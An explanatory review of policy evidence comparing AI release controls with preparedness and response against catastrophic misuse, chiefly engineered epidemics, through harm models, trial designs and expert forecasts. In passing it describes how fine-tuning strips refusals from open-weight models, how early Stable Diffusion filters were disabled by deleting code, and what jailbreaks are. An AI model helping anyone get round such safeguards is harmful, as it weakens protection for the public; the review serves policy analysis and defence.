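# Preparedness and response versus release controls against AI-enabled catastrophic misuse: the comparative evidence

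## What are release controls, and what are preparedness and response?

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means people deliberately using AI to cause very large harm, such as an epidemic or the failure of critical infrastructure. Release controls are one way to reduce this risk, and preparedness and response are another. Release controls are decisions developers or governments make, before or at release, about whether to release a model, who gets access to it and what limits it carries. Preparedness is work done before an attack to make it harder to carry out or less harmful, whichever AI model the attacker uses. Response is the work of detecting and containing an attack once it has begun, treating the victims, repairing the damage and trying to establish who was behind it.

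A single plan can combine release controls with preparedness and response. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, relies on refusal training, monitoring, user vetting and protection of the model against theft. It separately lists what it calls societal readiness, such as using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly. The reach of release controls, though, depends a good deal on where the model runs.

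### Hosted and open-weight models

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a request into an answer. The weights capture what the model has learned, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains, so anyone who has them can run the model and change it.

The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface, so the provider can monitor traffic, close an account or change a filter for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights without the developer's involvement, and the developer can't see what they do with them. People often loosely call these models "open source", although most releases leave out the training data and code.

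*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, sets out seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one released with its weights, data and code and no restrictions. The most important step for misuse is from letting customers adjust a hosted model through an interface to letting them download it, after which nobody can recall the weights. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take copies down, which hinders casual misusers, but a determined one can find a copy elsewhere. Users can also fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose) to remove the refusals that the developer put in.

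The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the danger from them lies mainly with well-resourced actors, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. But one capable group can remove a model's safeguards and share the modified version, which could extend the danger to actors with fewer resources.

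### One attack, step by step

Suppose a small group with little training in biology wants to start an epidemic. The prospect of arrest and punishment may deter it. That deterrent existed before AI and applies whichever tool the group plans to use.

If the group goes ahead, it looks for an AI system to explain what it does not know. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success that AI gives over what was available without it. Release controls are attempts to keep uplift from such groups. The developer may have withheld the weights, so that outsiders cannot run the model themselves or alter it. It may have chosen staged release, giving the model to progressively larger groups and looking for trouble at each stage. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, says that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives staged access as an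 example of a suitable mitigation. The developer may also have reserved the riskiest capabilities for vetted users, whose identity and purpose it has checked.

The version of a model released to the public usually has safeguards, which are limits built into the model or its service. Some are part of the weights, such as training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Others are separate from the weights, such as filters that block requests or answers. These filters are effective only to the extent that the provider controls the software. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights. In early versions, users could turn off the safety filter by removing a few lines of code. With a hosted model, they would instead have to find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing the request that gets around the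 safeguards.

A group that keeps trying on a hosted model may be subject to usage monitoring, in which the provider watches how people use the model after release and bans accounts or reports them to the authorities. A ban stops the group only if it can't get equivalent help elsewhere. Displacement is the share of blocked attackers who do get such help, from another model, account or tool. If displacement is high, a release control may block many requests but prevent few attacks.

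Even with advice from an AI system, the group still needs biological material, equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. It might order some of the material from companies that make DNA to specification. Those companies can screen orders by flagging dangerous sequences and checking the customer before they make anything. Screening is a downstream barrier, a preparedness measure that stops an attack at a later step outside the AI system. Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan suggest other barriers in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Governments could track access to dangerous materials, and could ask trusted experts to attempt the prohibited activity themselves to reveal gaps.

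If the group gets through all this and carries out its attack, what happens next depends on how soon someone notices. Early-detection networks may pick up the pathogen, health workers trace contacts and quarantine the exposed, and doctors draw on stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment. Investigators look for the culprits, and governments may later change the rules on whatever the group exploited. Buying a stockpile counts as preparedness and using it counts as response, so the two terms differ more in timing than in kind.

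The response to an attack on a power grid or a hospital network would follow the same order, but with different measures at each step. Multi-factor authentication and regular searches for software flaws, both examples from Bengio and colleagues, would take the place of DNA screening. Operators would isolate infected systems, much as health workers would impose quarantine, and rebuild from offline backups.

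### Changing the capability or adapting to it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a more formal way to sort these measures, using a causal chain with five links: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, a user puts it to harmful use, the use produces an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact in lives, money or national security. Policy can intervene just before any link.

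Interventions before development and before diffusion are "capability-modifying": they affect which capabilities exist and who has them. Training a model to refuse belongs to development. Staged release, and keeping a model behind an interface, belong to diffusion. (Diffusion can also escape the developer's control. Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and within a week of that the weights had leaked online.)

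The other three kinds make up adaptation, which the paper defines as reducing the expected harm while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. Defence lowers the chance or extent of the initial harm if that use occurs. Remedy limits the consequences of that initial harm.

The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, messages tailored to trick a particular person into giving up access. For a company, avoidance means making the names and contact details of its staff hard to find. Defence means training staff to spot such emails and letting only a few people reach sensitive files. Remedy means having false documents planted among the real ones, so that a thief cannot tell which are real. For a terrorist cyberattack on infrastructure, the paper suggests international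 agreements on prosecution as avoidance, AI tools that find and fix flaws as defence, and backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid as remedy.

The paper's worked cases do not include a biological attack, but its scheme also applies to one. In the table, the first infections count as the initial harm.

| Measure | Step of the imagined attack | Place in the framework | If the attacker uses an open-weight model |
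|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | AI help | Development | Fine-tuning can remove them |
| Withheld weights, staged release, vetted access | AI help | Diffusion | No effect on that model |
| Usage monitoring and filters on a provider's servers | AI help | Diffusion | No effect |
| Threat of punishment | Intention | Avoidance | Still applies |
| Screening of DNA orders | Materials | Avoidance | Still applies |
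| Protective equipment for those first exposed | Execution | Defence | Still applies |
| Contact tracing and quarantine | Harm | Remedy | Still applies |
| Stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics | Recovery | Remedy | Still applies |

Some of these placements depend on which event one chooses as the initial harm. If it is the epidemic rather than the first infections, quarantine counts as a defence instead of a remedy. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge this and advise choosing the harm of interest first, then working out the other links from there.

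The field has no settled vocabulary for preparedness and response. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for roughly the two together, and "resilience" for a society's capacity to adapt. Bengio and colleagues cover much the same ground under "societal resilience", which they define as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, so adaptation is only one part of it.

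### Two measures that resist the division

Usage monitoring is hard to classify. It happens after release, often in reaction to an attempt at harm, so it looks like response. But it works only while the provider keeps control of the weights, so it depends on an earlier decision about release. Bernardi and colleagues count monitoring requests and removing abusive customers as capability-modifying, and Shah and colleagues likewise group monitoring with access restrictions. Anderljung and Hazell have classified revoking a user's access both ways. Their paper lists it among interventions on capabilities, while *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, their own summary of that paper, lists it among responses to harm, next to prosecution.

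DNA-order screening poses the reverse problem, because it is prevention, as release controls are, but does not act on the AI. Under Bernardi and colleagues' definitions it is avoidance, since it limits access to a resource that the harmful act requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also places it under societal resilience. Anderljung and Hazell instead divide misuse into three stages (acquiring capabilities, causing harm, facing the response) and include non-AI capabilities in the first, with export controls on chemical weapons precursors as an example. Their reasoning would put DNA screening on the same side as restrictions on models. Governments have adopted screening as AI policy. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that the United States' AI Action Plan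 requires federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers with robust screening.

These classification choices can decide which side seems to win a comparison. Suppose ten groups ask a hosted model for help and the provider bans four of them after a few suspicious requests. The four bans count as successes for release controls if a reviewer classifies monitoring as a release control, and for preparedness and response if the reviewer classifies it as response. Either way, the result doesn't apply to an open-weight model, which has no provider to ban users. Similarly, a trial in which DNA suppliers caught most dangerous orders would count for restriction under one scheme and for adaptation under another. Pooling results within a category is also risky, because a jailbreak that defeats a model's refusals is not evidence about what withholding the model would have achieved. It is safer to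 tie each result to a particular measure and kind of model, count monitoring separately, and treat DNA screening as preparedness, because it works regardless of which model the attacker used, if any.

The choice between release controls and preparedness matters partly because governments have limited money, political attention and time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when defences can still be built. Preparedness needs legislation, budgets and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the executive can restrict a few companies by itself. Kapoor and Narayanan think this makes restriction tempting even where it is the weaker policy. Others hold that some capabilities are too dangerous to leave unrestricted. The evidence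 so far does little to settle the matter. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work in an AI context, and they also call the real-world effectiveness of safeguards on open-weight models uncertain. No known study measures release controls and preparedness against the same outcome.

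## What would show that one works better than the other?

A study comparing release controls with preparedness and response would have to measure the effects of both in the same unit of harm, estimate what would have happened without each, assume the same attackers for both, and count what each costs. Without such a study, these four conditions help in judging how much a given piece of evidence shows about which works better.

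### Conditions for a fair comparison

The choice of outcome measure can determine in advance which approach appears to work better. If researchers count the epidemics that attackers start, stockpiled vaccines will appear to have almost no effect, because doctors use them only after an epidemic has begun. A count of deaths would reflect both prevented attacks and shortened epidemics. The best single measure is probably expected deaths per year (the yearly chance of a successful attack multiplied by the deaths it would cause), but it treats a 1% chance of a million deaths as equal to 10,000 certain deaths, and many people would pay more to avoid the 1% chance of a million.

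The counterfactual is what would have happened without the measure. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) shows how much conclusions can depend on it, in a review of early studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. In 2023, Soice and colleagues gave chatbots to three small groups of students with no scientific training and concluded that such tools would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But no group worked with the internet alone, so the study couldn't isolate what the chatbots had added. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, then randomly assigned 45 people to plan an attack either with the internet alone or with the internet and a chatbot. The plans made with a chatbot did not score significantly higher. These studies tested models that are now several generations old, so they are no guide to current risk, but they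 still show why such studies need a comparison group.

For a release control, the right counterfactual is usually a world in which the attacker still has every other available model. Researchers call the danger a new model adds to that world its marginal risk. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues warn that small marginal increases can accumulate. A developer who compares each new open-weight model only with the previous one may find little added risk every time, even as the total rises. A comparison therefore needs a fixed starting point as well as a counterfactual.

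Results also depend on whom a study counts as an attacker. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI for hacking, reports that without a restricted frontier model, AI found none of nine software flaws when it worked alone. It found all nine when it used a scaffold, which is software that guides a model through a task. Experts had spent months refining this one. Nine cases is a small test, but a typical attacker could not build such a scaffold, so the restriction would hold that attacker back. State-aligned groups and organised criminals could build one, and others could use it once somebody published it. Comparing a trial of a release control on novices with a trial of software patching against state hackers would therefore provide little evidence about which measure is better.

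The downsides of the two approaches are hard to compare because they fall on different people. Release controls take useful tools away from legitimate users. Bengio and colleagues note in the safety report that removing dangerous knowledge from a model also limits some beneficial uses, and that monitoring can hinder legitimate safety research. Preparedness takes public money and staff, but some of that spending also helps against natural epidemics and ordinary crime. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than 50 experts, some of whom called this "no-regret" capacity. A fair comparison would count those side benefits in favour of preparedness and count the research that release controls prevent against them.

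### A simple model of harm

A short formula for the expected harm in a year, H, brings most of these conditions together:

H = N[a·p1 + (1 − a)·p0]·L

- N is the number of attempts a year.
- a is the share of attempts that get help from AI.
- p1 is the chance of success with that help, and p0 the chance without it. Uplift is the gap between them.
- L is the loss from each success, in deaths or money.

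A release control changes a. If it blocks a share c of the attackers who would have had AI help, and a share d of those blocked find equivalent help elsewhere (displacement), then a falls to a(1 − c(1 − d)). Response lowers L. Preparedness can change several variables. For instance, the threat of arrest lowers N, while DNA-order screening lowers both p1 and p0.

The numbers in this example are invented only to show how the formula behaves. There are ten attempts a year, half with AI help. An attempt succeeds 2% of the time with help and 0.5% of the time without. Each success causes one unit of loss. H is then 10 × (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.005) × 1 = 0.125, or an average of one success every eight years.

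| Measure (invented numbers) | Expected yearly harm | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | – |
| Control that blocks 80%, no displacement | 0.065 | 48% |
| Same control, half of those blocked find other help | 0.095 | 24% |
| Same control, nine in ten find other help | 0.119 | 5% |
| Perfect control, no displacement | 0.050 | 60% |
| Response that lowers the loss per success by 30% | 0.0875 | 30% |

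With these numbers, the control that blocks 80% reduces harm by 48% × (1 − d). It therefore reduces harm less than the response does once d exceeds 0.375, meaning that more than three in eight blocked attackers find equivalent help. (A later section covers the evidence on how many do.) DNA screening that stopped 30% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, whether or not they used AI, would reduce harm by exactly as much as the response, because the formula multiplies the chance of success by the loss.

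Even a perfect control removes only 60% of the harm, because some attackers succeed without AI. The real limit depends on how often they do. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a more detailed model of the same kind for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. Its six parameters are the number of people in each of several groups, the share able to make the virus, the share who would still fail or be caught, the share who try in a given year, the chance that an attack takes off, and the deaths if it does. Righetti put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% at baseline and 1.0% with a hypothetical future AI that could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, with no further mitigations. A perfect control would return the risk to baseline, removing about 85% of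 it.

The percentages in the table don't depend on the number of attempts a year (N) or the deaths per success (L), because both multiply everything and so cancel out of any comparison of proportional reductions. That helps, since N and L are among the hardest quantities to estimate. Righetti's central figure for the scenario with AI is 14,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record) reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower but equally uncertain estimates, with a median of 8,000 and a range from 550 to 250,000. Someone that unsure of the total could still have good grounds for saying which measure reduces it more. N and L do matter when deciding whether a measure is worth its cost, since removing a third of a tiny risk may not be.

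Among other simplifications, the formula treats all attackers alike, which hides the problem that *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* raises. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI makes novices ten times as likely to succeed and that a fifth of blocked novices find a substitute. The control that blocks 80% then cuts the harm from novices by 52%. If AI makes professionals only one and a half times as likely to succeed, and nine in ten of those blocked find a substitute, the same control cuts the harm from professionals by less than 2%, so an average over the two groups would not describe either accurately.

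The example also treats the number of attempts as fixed. Righetti assumed instead that more capable AI would double the rate of attempts among people without a doctorate in laboratory biology, because more of them would think an attack feasible. If so, a release control would lower N as well as a, and the example understates the control's benefit.

Specialists have long argued over whether this kind of arithmetic suits terrorism. Righetti points to two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, who reached very different conclusions with similar models. So it is safer to use the formula to list what one would need to find out than to make a forecast.

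### Why a quiet decade would prove little

Catastrophes are too rare to test a measure by adopting it and seeing whether they follow. Suppose the yearly risk is 1.5% without the measure and 0.4% with it, two levels that come from an expert survey described in the next section. Ten years without a catastrophe would then be likely either way, with a chance of 86% without the measure (0.985^10) and 96% with it.

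A quiet decade is therefore likely whether or not the measure works, and only about 1.12 times as likely if it works as if it does nothing. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally probable should move from 50% to about 53% confidence that the measure works after ten quiet years. At that rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take around 270 quiet years, and nobody expects the underlying risk to stay constant for that long.

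We would learn more from a catastrophe than from a year without one, because a catastrophe is 3.75 times as likely in any given year at the higher risk as at the lower. But a single catastrophe wouldn't prove that the measure had failed, since even a measure that cut the annual risk to 0.4% would leave a 4% chance of at least one in ten years. And because most countries will have both some release controls and some preparedness, the outcome wouldn't show which of them had failed.

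Frequent, smaller attacks such as ransomware would supply far more data, but the results are hard to apply to catastrophic misuse. A criminal who wants a ransom may give up on a well-defended hospital and try another, whereas a group that wants to cause mass death may keep going for years. Evidence from common crime is therefore useful for estimating how quickly defenders can patch or recover, but less useful for estimating how many determined attackers a barrier would stop.

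### Why counts of blocks, bans and patches do not add up

Since catastrophes are rare, companies and governments tend to report on their activity instead. Each of the counts they usually report is only loosely related to a term in the formula.

Blocked requests bear on c, the share of attackers whom a control stops, but a filter counts requests rather than people, and one attacker may send a hundred while a curious student sends a few. The number of banned accounts doesn't show how many of their owners opened another. A patch lowers p1 and p0 only if an attacker would have used the flaw it fixes. Days to detection affect L by an amount that depends on the attack. If the number of cases doubles every five days, detecting an outbreak ten days sooner means finding it at a quarter of the size. For a poison that doesn't spread, ten days might make hardly any difference to the number of deaths.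 There is therefore no single rate for converting between bans, patches and days of earlier detection.

Even the direction of a count can be misleading. A rise in blocked requests could mean that the filter has improved or that more people are attempting misuse. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, reports that new AI capabilities increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Whether that helps or harms security depends on whether maintainers can fix the flaws before attackers exploit them.

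Detection systems have a similar problem. BioWatch, a United States programme to detect the release of biological agents in cities, has often raised false alarms because of naturally occurring microbes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this undermined trust in the system and complicated a rapid response. Counting its alarms would have overstated its effectiveness, and so would measuring only how quickly it raised them, since officials who distrust an alarm may wait before they act on it.

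Even with better counts, it would be unclear how to divide the credit when several measures are in place. In the earlier invented example, the response and the control that blocks 80% with no displacement together reduce expected harm by 64%, from 0.125 to 0.0455. This is less than the 78% obtained by adding their separate effects, because the response cannot reduce harm from attacks that the control has prevented. Counting the control first credits it with 0.060 of the reduction and the response with 0.0195, while counting the response first credits it with 0.0375 and the control with 0.042. The control gets more credit in both orders, but about three times as much as the response in the first and only slightly more in the second.

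The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory, divides such credit by averaging each measure's contribution over every possible order of adding the measures. Here it gives the control 0.051 and the response 0.0285. This split is a convention for sharing credit, and a government deciding what to fund next would instead need to know how much each measure would add to what is already in place. That amount can differ between countries, since a country with excellent hospitals and no DNA screening has different gaps from one with DNA screening and poor hospitals.

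### Studies that could compare them

An end-to-end exercise would come closest to meeting all four conditions. Teams would attempt an imitation attack from planning to completion, using harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. The organisers would randomly assign each team an unrestricted AI model, a restricted one or no AI. They would also randomly vary whether suppliers screened a team's orders and whether detection was quick or slow. Because every team would be working towards the same outcome, the organisers could directly compare restricting the model with strengthening a defence, and record the cost of each.

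Teams that the restricted model refuses must be free to look for help elsewhere. If the organisers confine them to a single model, displacement is zero by design and the release control will look more effective than it is.

Several groups have proposed parts of this. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues call for more uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with and without an AI system. They also say field tests could start small and widen in stages, as drug trials do. Peppin and colleagues want researchers to study the whole chain of steps in a biological attack, not only a model's knowledge. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable asked for tests that reflect how people actually work, including switching between models and linking tools together. Righetti has shown how a trial result could feed into a model that estimates harm. One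 of that model's thresholds is met if AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise an influenza virus in a randomised trial.

The main practical obstacle is the number of teams an exercise would need. With success rates as low as those in the invented example (2% with AI and 0.5% without), it would take roughly 860 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The RAND study had 45 participants, and a later one by OpenAI had 100. Organisers could test each step separately, since people succeed at single steps more often, and then multiply the success rates. But that works only if success at one step doesn't change the odds of success at the next. When Peppin and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, they knew of no empirical study that connected access to information with the later steps.

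Staggered access for defenders would be easier to arrange, at least in computer security. Suppose a developer has a model that is good at finding software flaws and plans to give it to hospitals and utilities before the public. The developer probably can't serve them all at once. If it chooses the order by lottery, researchers can compare breaches, losses and hours of disruption between the organisations that have the model and those still waiting. Medical researchers use a similar design, the stepped-wedge trial, when they introduce a treatment that everyone will eventually receive.

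Such a trial would measure how much defenders gain from a head start, and so how useful the extra time from a staged release is. Two things could distort the result. If an early user finds a flaw in shared software, the resulting patch may protect everyone, which would make early access look less useful than it is. Attackers may also switch to the organisations still waiting, which would make early access look more useful than it is. Without a lottery, the best-prepared organisations would probably apply first, and they would have suffered fewer breaches anyway. The safety report mentions that governments can encourage companies to offer early and discounted access for resilience work. Allocating that access by lottery would add little to the cost.

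Governments and companies have made the most visible start on the third option, pooled incident data. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have committed to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. The safety report, published in February 2026, judged it too early to assess how this had affected resilience. The Singapore Consensus lists shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents as a research priority. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) sorts the steps people have taken after real AI incidents into categories such as limits on a system's features, restrictions on who may use it, court action and financial penalties. A common scheme of this kind would let researchers combine records from many companies.

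Categories alone can't show which step worked, however. Organisations tend to take the strongest measures after the worst incidents, so a simple comparison might make strong measures look harmful. Incident databases also miss the attacks that a control prevented altogether. To estimate how often blocked attackers move to another company's service, companies would need to record failed attempts and find a lawful way to recognise the same attacker across services.

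Resilience has begun to receive money and attention, but testing it has received less. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes a societal resilience programme at the UK government's AI Security Institute that includes studying how people deploy AI in the real world. The institute has also offered up to £4 million in seed grants, of up to £200,000 each, for projects that safeguard societal systems. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

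Official reviews acknowledge that little is known. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues note that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and their examples of resilience measures come from precedents that did not involve AI. The Singapore Consensus made societal resilience a fourth pillar of its research agenda in 2026, on the grounds that growing misuse had shown prevention to be insufficient. But it also states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Failures of prevention are a reason to want a second line of defence, but they aren't evidence that it works, or that extra money would do more good there than if spent on improving prevention.

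The speed of research may be as much of a problem as money. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable observed that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022. A three-year trial of a release control may describe a model that attackers no longer use. Findings about how fast a hospital recovers, or how many dangerous orders a DNA supplier catches, should stay valid for longer, though these studies too will need repeating as AI gets better at helping people evade the checks.

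## What have experts estimated when asked to compare them?

Without such trials, the closest thing to a direct comparison is a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), who report the results in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked specialists how much restrictions on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders would together reduce the risk of an epidemic. The survey covered release controls and a downstream barrier but not outbreak response, so it provides no estimate of what vaccines, stockpiles or early detection would achieve.

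### The 2025 survey

FRI surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. The institute's own summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that the experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers from biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. FRI invited the superforecasters because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

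All respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached various levels of capability by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting experiments. Respondents also estimated how much mitigation would help if AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

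| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both kinds of measure in place | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' estimates for the capability scenarios were similar. The experts estimated that the two kinds of measure would also bring risk close to baseline if AI enabled only 10% of non-experts.

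Respondents judged ambitious versions of both measures. The release measure required frontier models to be proprietary, with closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaks. The preparedness measure had major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen both customers and orders. If every new frontier model is closed, attackers are much less able to switch to another model than if a single company withholds its own.

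The 0.4% estimate is for the whole package, so it doesn't show how much each measure contributed. The package removes 68% of the total risk in the influenza scenario and 89% of the risk that AI added. The formula from the previous section shows how widely the contributions of the two measures could vary. If release controls can only remove the risk that AI adds (0.95 percentage points here), while screening stops some share of all attacks, then each row below is consistent with 0.4% for the two together.

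| Share of attacks that screening stops | Share of AI's added risk that release controls remove | Risk with release controls alone | Risk with screening alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 0.40% | 1.25% |
| 30% | 71% | 0.57% | 0.88% |
| 50% | 47% | 0.80% | 0.63% |
| 68% | 0% | 1.25% | 0.40% |

Someone who believed that screening stops 30% of attacks would want release controls first, and someone who believed that it stops 50% would want screening first, but both would have answered 0.4%. The two measures are equally good when screening stops about 43% of attacks. This simplified calculation assumes that the measures work independently and treats the median answers as if one person had given them. The survey can therefore support the claim that the two measures together would help a great deal, but not a ranking of them.

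The outcome FRI chose would have allowed at least a partial test of response. An outbreak that health officials contained at 20,000 deaths would fall below the threshold and count as a success, but reducing the toll from ten million to one million would not count as an improvement.

### How accurate the forecasters were

Most respondents thought AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. In April 2025, two months after the survey closed, FRI and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. FRI also thought AI had probably reached another of the capabilities, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

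Two of the estimates also seem inconsistent. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched virologists on a written test and 1.25% if it enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, though the latter seems much closer to an actual attack. One possible defence is that skill at troubleshooting would carry over to viruses worse than influenza. People may also be unable to reliably distinguish such similar probabilities for an event like this one.

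*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later study by Parry, Williams and colleagues, tested forecasts against the results of a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. It surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came in. In the trial, novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet.

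| | Novices completing all three core tasks, internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but in the trial it made no statistically significant difference. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups of forecasters were small. The differences between the groups were also not statistically significant, although the groups ranked in the same order in more than three-quarters of random resamples of the data.

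AI passed a difficult test sooner than forecasters expected, but it helped beginners at the bench less than they expected. The overestimate of uplift matters more for comparing measures, because release controls can only remove uplift. In the survey's influenza scenario, a perfect release control would cut the risk by 76%, from 1.25% to 0.3%. If AI had instead raised the risk only to 0.5%, the same control would cut it by 40%. Screening that stopped 30% of attacks would do so in either case. Forecasters who expect too much uplift will therefore tend to overrate release controls relative to screening.

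That argument may not hold for long, because the trial used models from the summer of 2025 and later ones may help more. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected a success rate with AI of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Those increases are modest, but forecasters in the earlier survey had predicted that AI would reach a benchmark at least five years later than it did.

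Comparing the two surveys gives a further reason for caution. If the experts' 1.5% had been a firm estimate, the news in April 2025 that AI had matched the virologists should have pushed estimates for 2028 towards it. Active Site first approached FRI about its trial in August 2025, and the panel FRI then surveyed gave a median of 0.3%, the same as the old baseline. The new question was, if anything, broader, since it also covered accidental releases and outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The panel was different and had a larger share of superforecasters, so this isn't a clean test. FRI told TIME that it planned to put the questions to the original respondents again, which would be a better test.

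One explanation is that specialists took the test less seriously once a model had passed it. Another is that people raise their estimates more when they imagine an alarming capability than when it actually arrives. If so, the fall to 0.4% is doubtful too, because respondents gave that estimate while imagining reassuring policies.

Estimates also varied widely, with the middle half of answers in the later survey running from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The 15 respondents who had best predicted the laboratory trial's results gave a similar median risk, 0.18%. Of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, which brought the median down to 0.2%. Their answers moved noticeably closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so it is hard to say how much of the agreement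 came from evidence.

The answers to hypothetical questions may be the most useful here. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that a future trial found 25% of novices succeeding with AI, against 5% without it. The median estimate of outbreak risk then rose to 0.7%. Respondents thought that making novices five times as likely to succeed at the laboratory work would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker has other obstacles to get past. On those figures, a control that removed all of the laboratory uplift would reduce the risk by a little over half.

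### Righetti's six parameters

Righetti's model divides bioterrorism into stages, so it can show where a measure would act, unlike a single overall percentage. It defines a small group as having at most five members, and an epidemic as an outbreak that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. It excludes states and larger organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to build weapons of mass destruction.

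Righetti estimates four of the model's six parameters separately for three groups of people. The table shows three of those four parameters, and the fourth is the share of people the authorities would catch or stop.

| Central estimate | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Science or engineering degree | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
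| Able to make a virus, with AI coaching | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI coaching | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

Righetti keeps the remaining parameters the same with and without AI, including a 20% chance that an attack takes off and 2.5 million deaths if it does.

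Righetti based these values on case studies of past bioterrorism, interviews with biologists and biosecurity experts, and data from a forecasting survey. Where bioterrorism has no precedent, he looked for comparable events in other fields. The model depends most on how hard the laboratory work is, but the evidence on that is the weakest. He describes it as limited, with only medium agreement among experts. The evidence is better on how hard it is to get the materials, which he rates as an obstacle of medium difficulty.

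Righetti's results resemble FRI's. AI coaching raises the risk about sevenfold in his model, and the median expert in FRI's survey estimated a fivefold rise if AI matched the virologists. But Righetti also co-wrote the FRI study, and he thanks FRI for helping with the survey of reviewers who checked his model. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if separate teams had reached the same answer.

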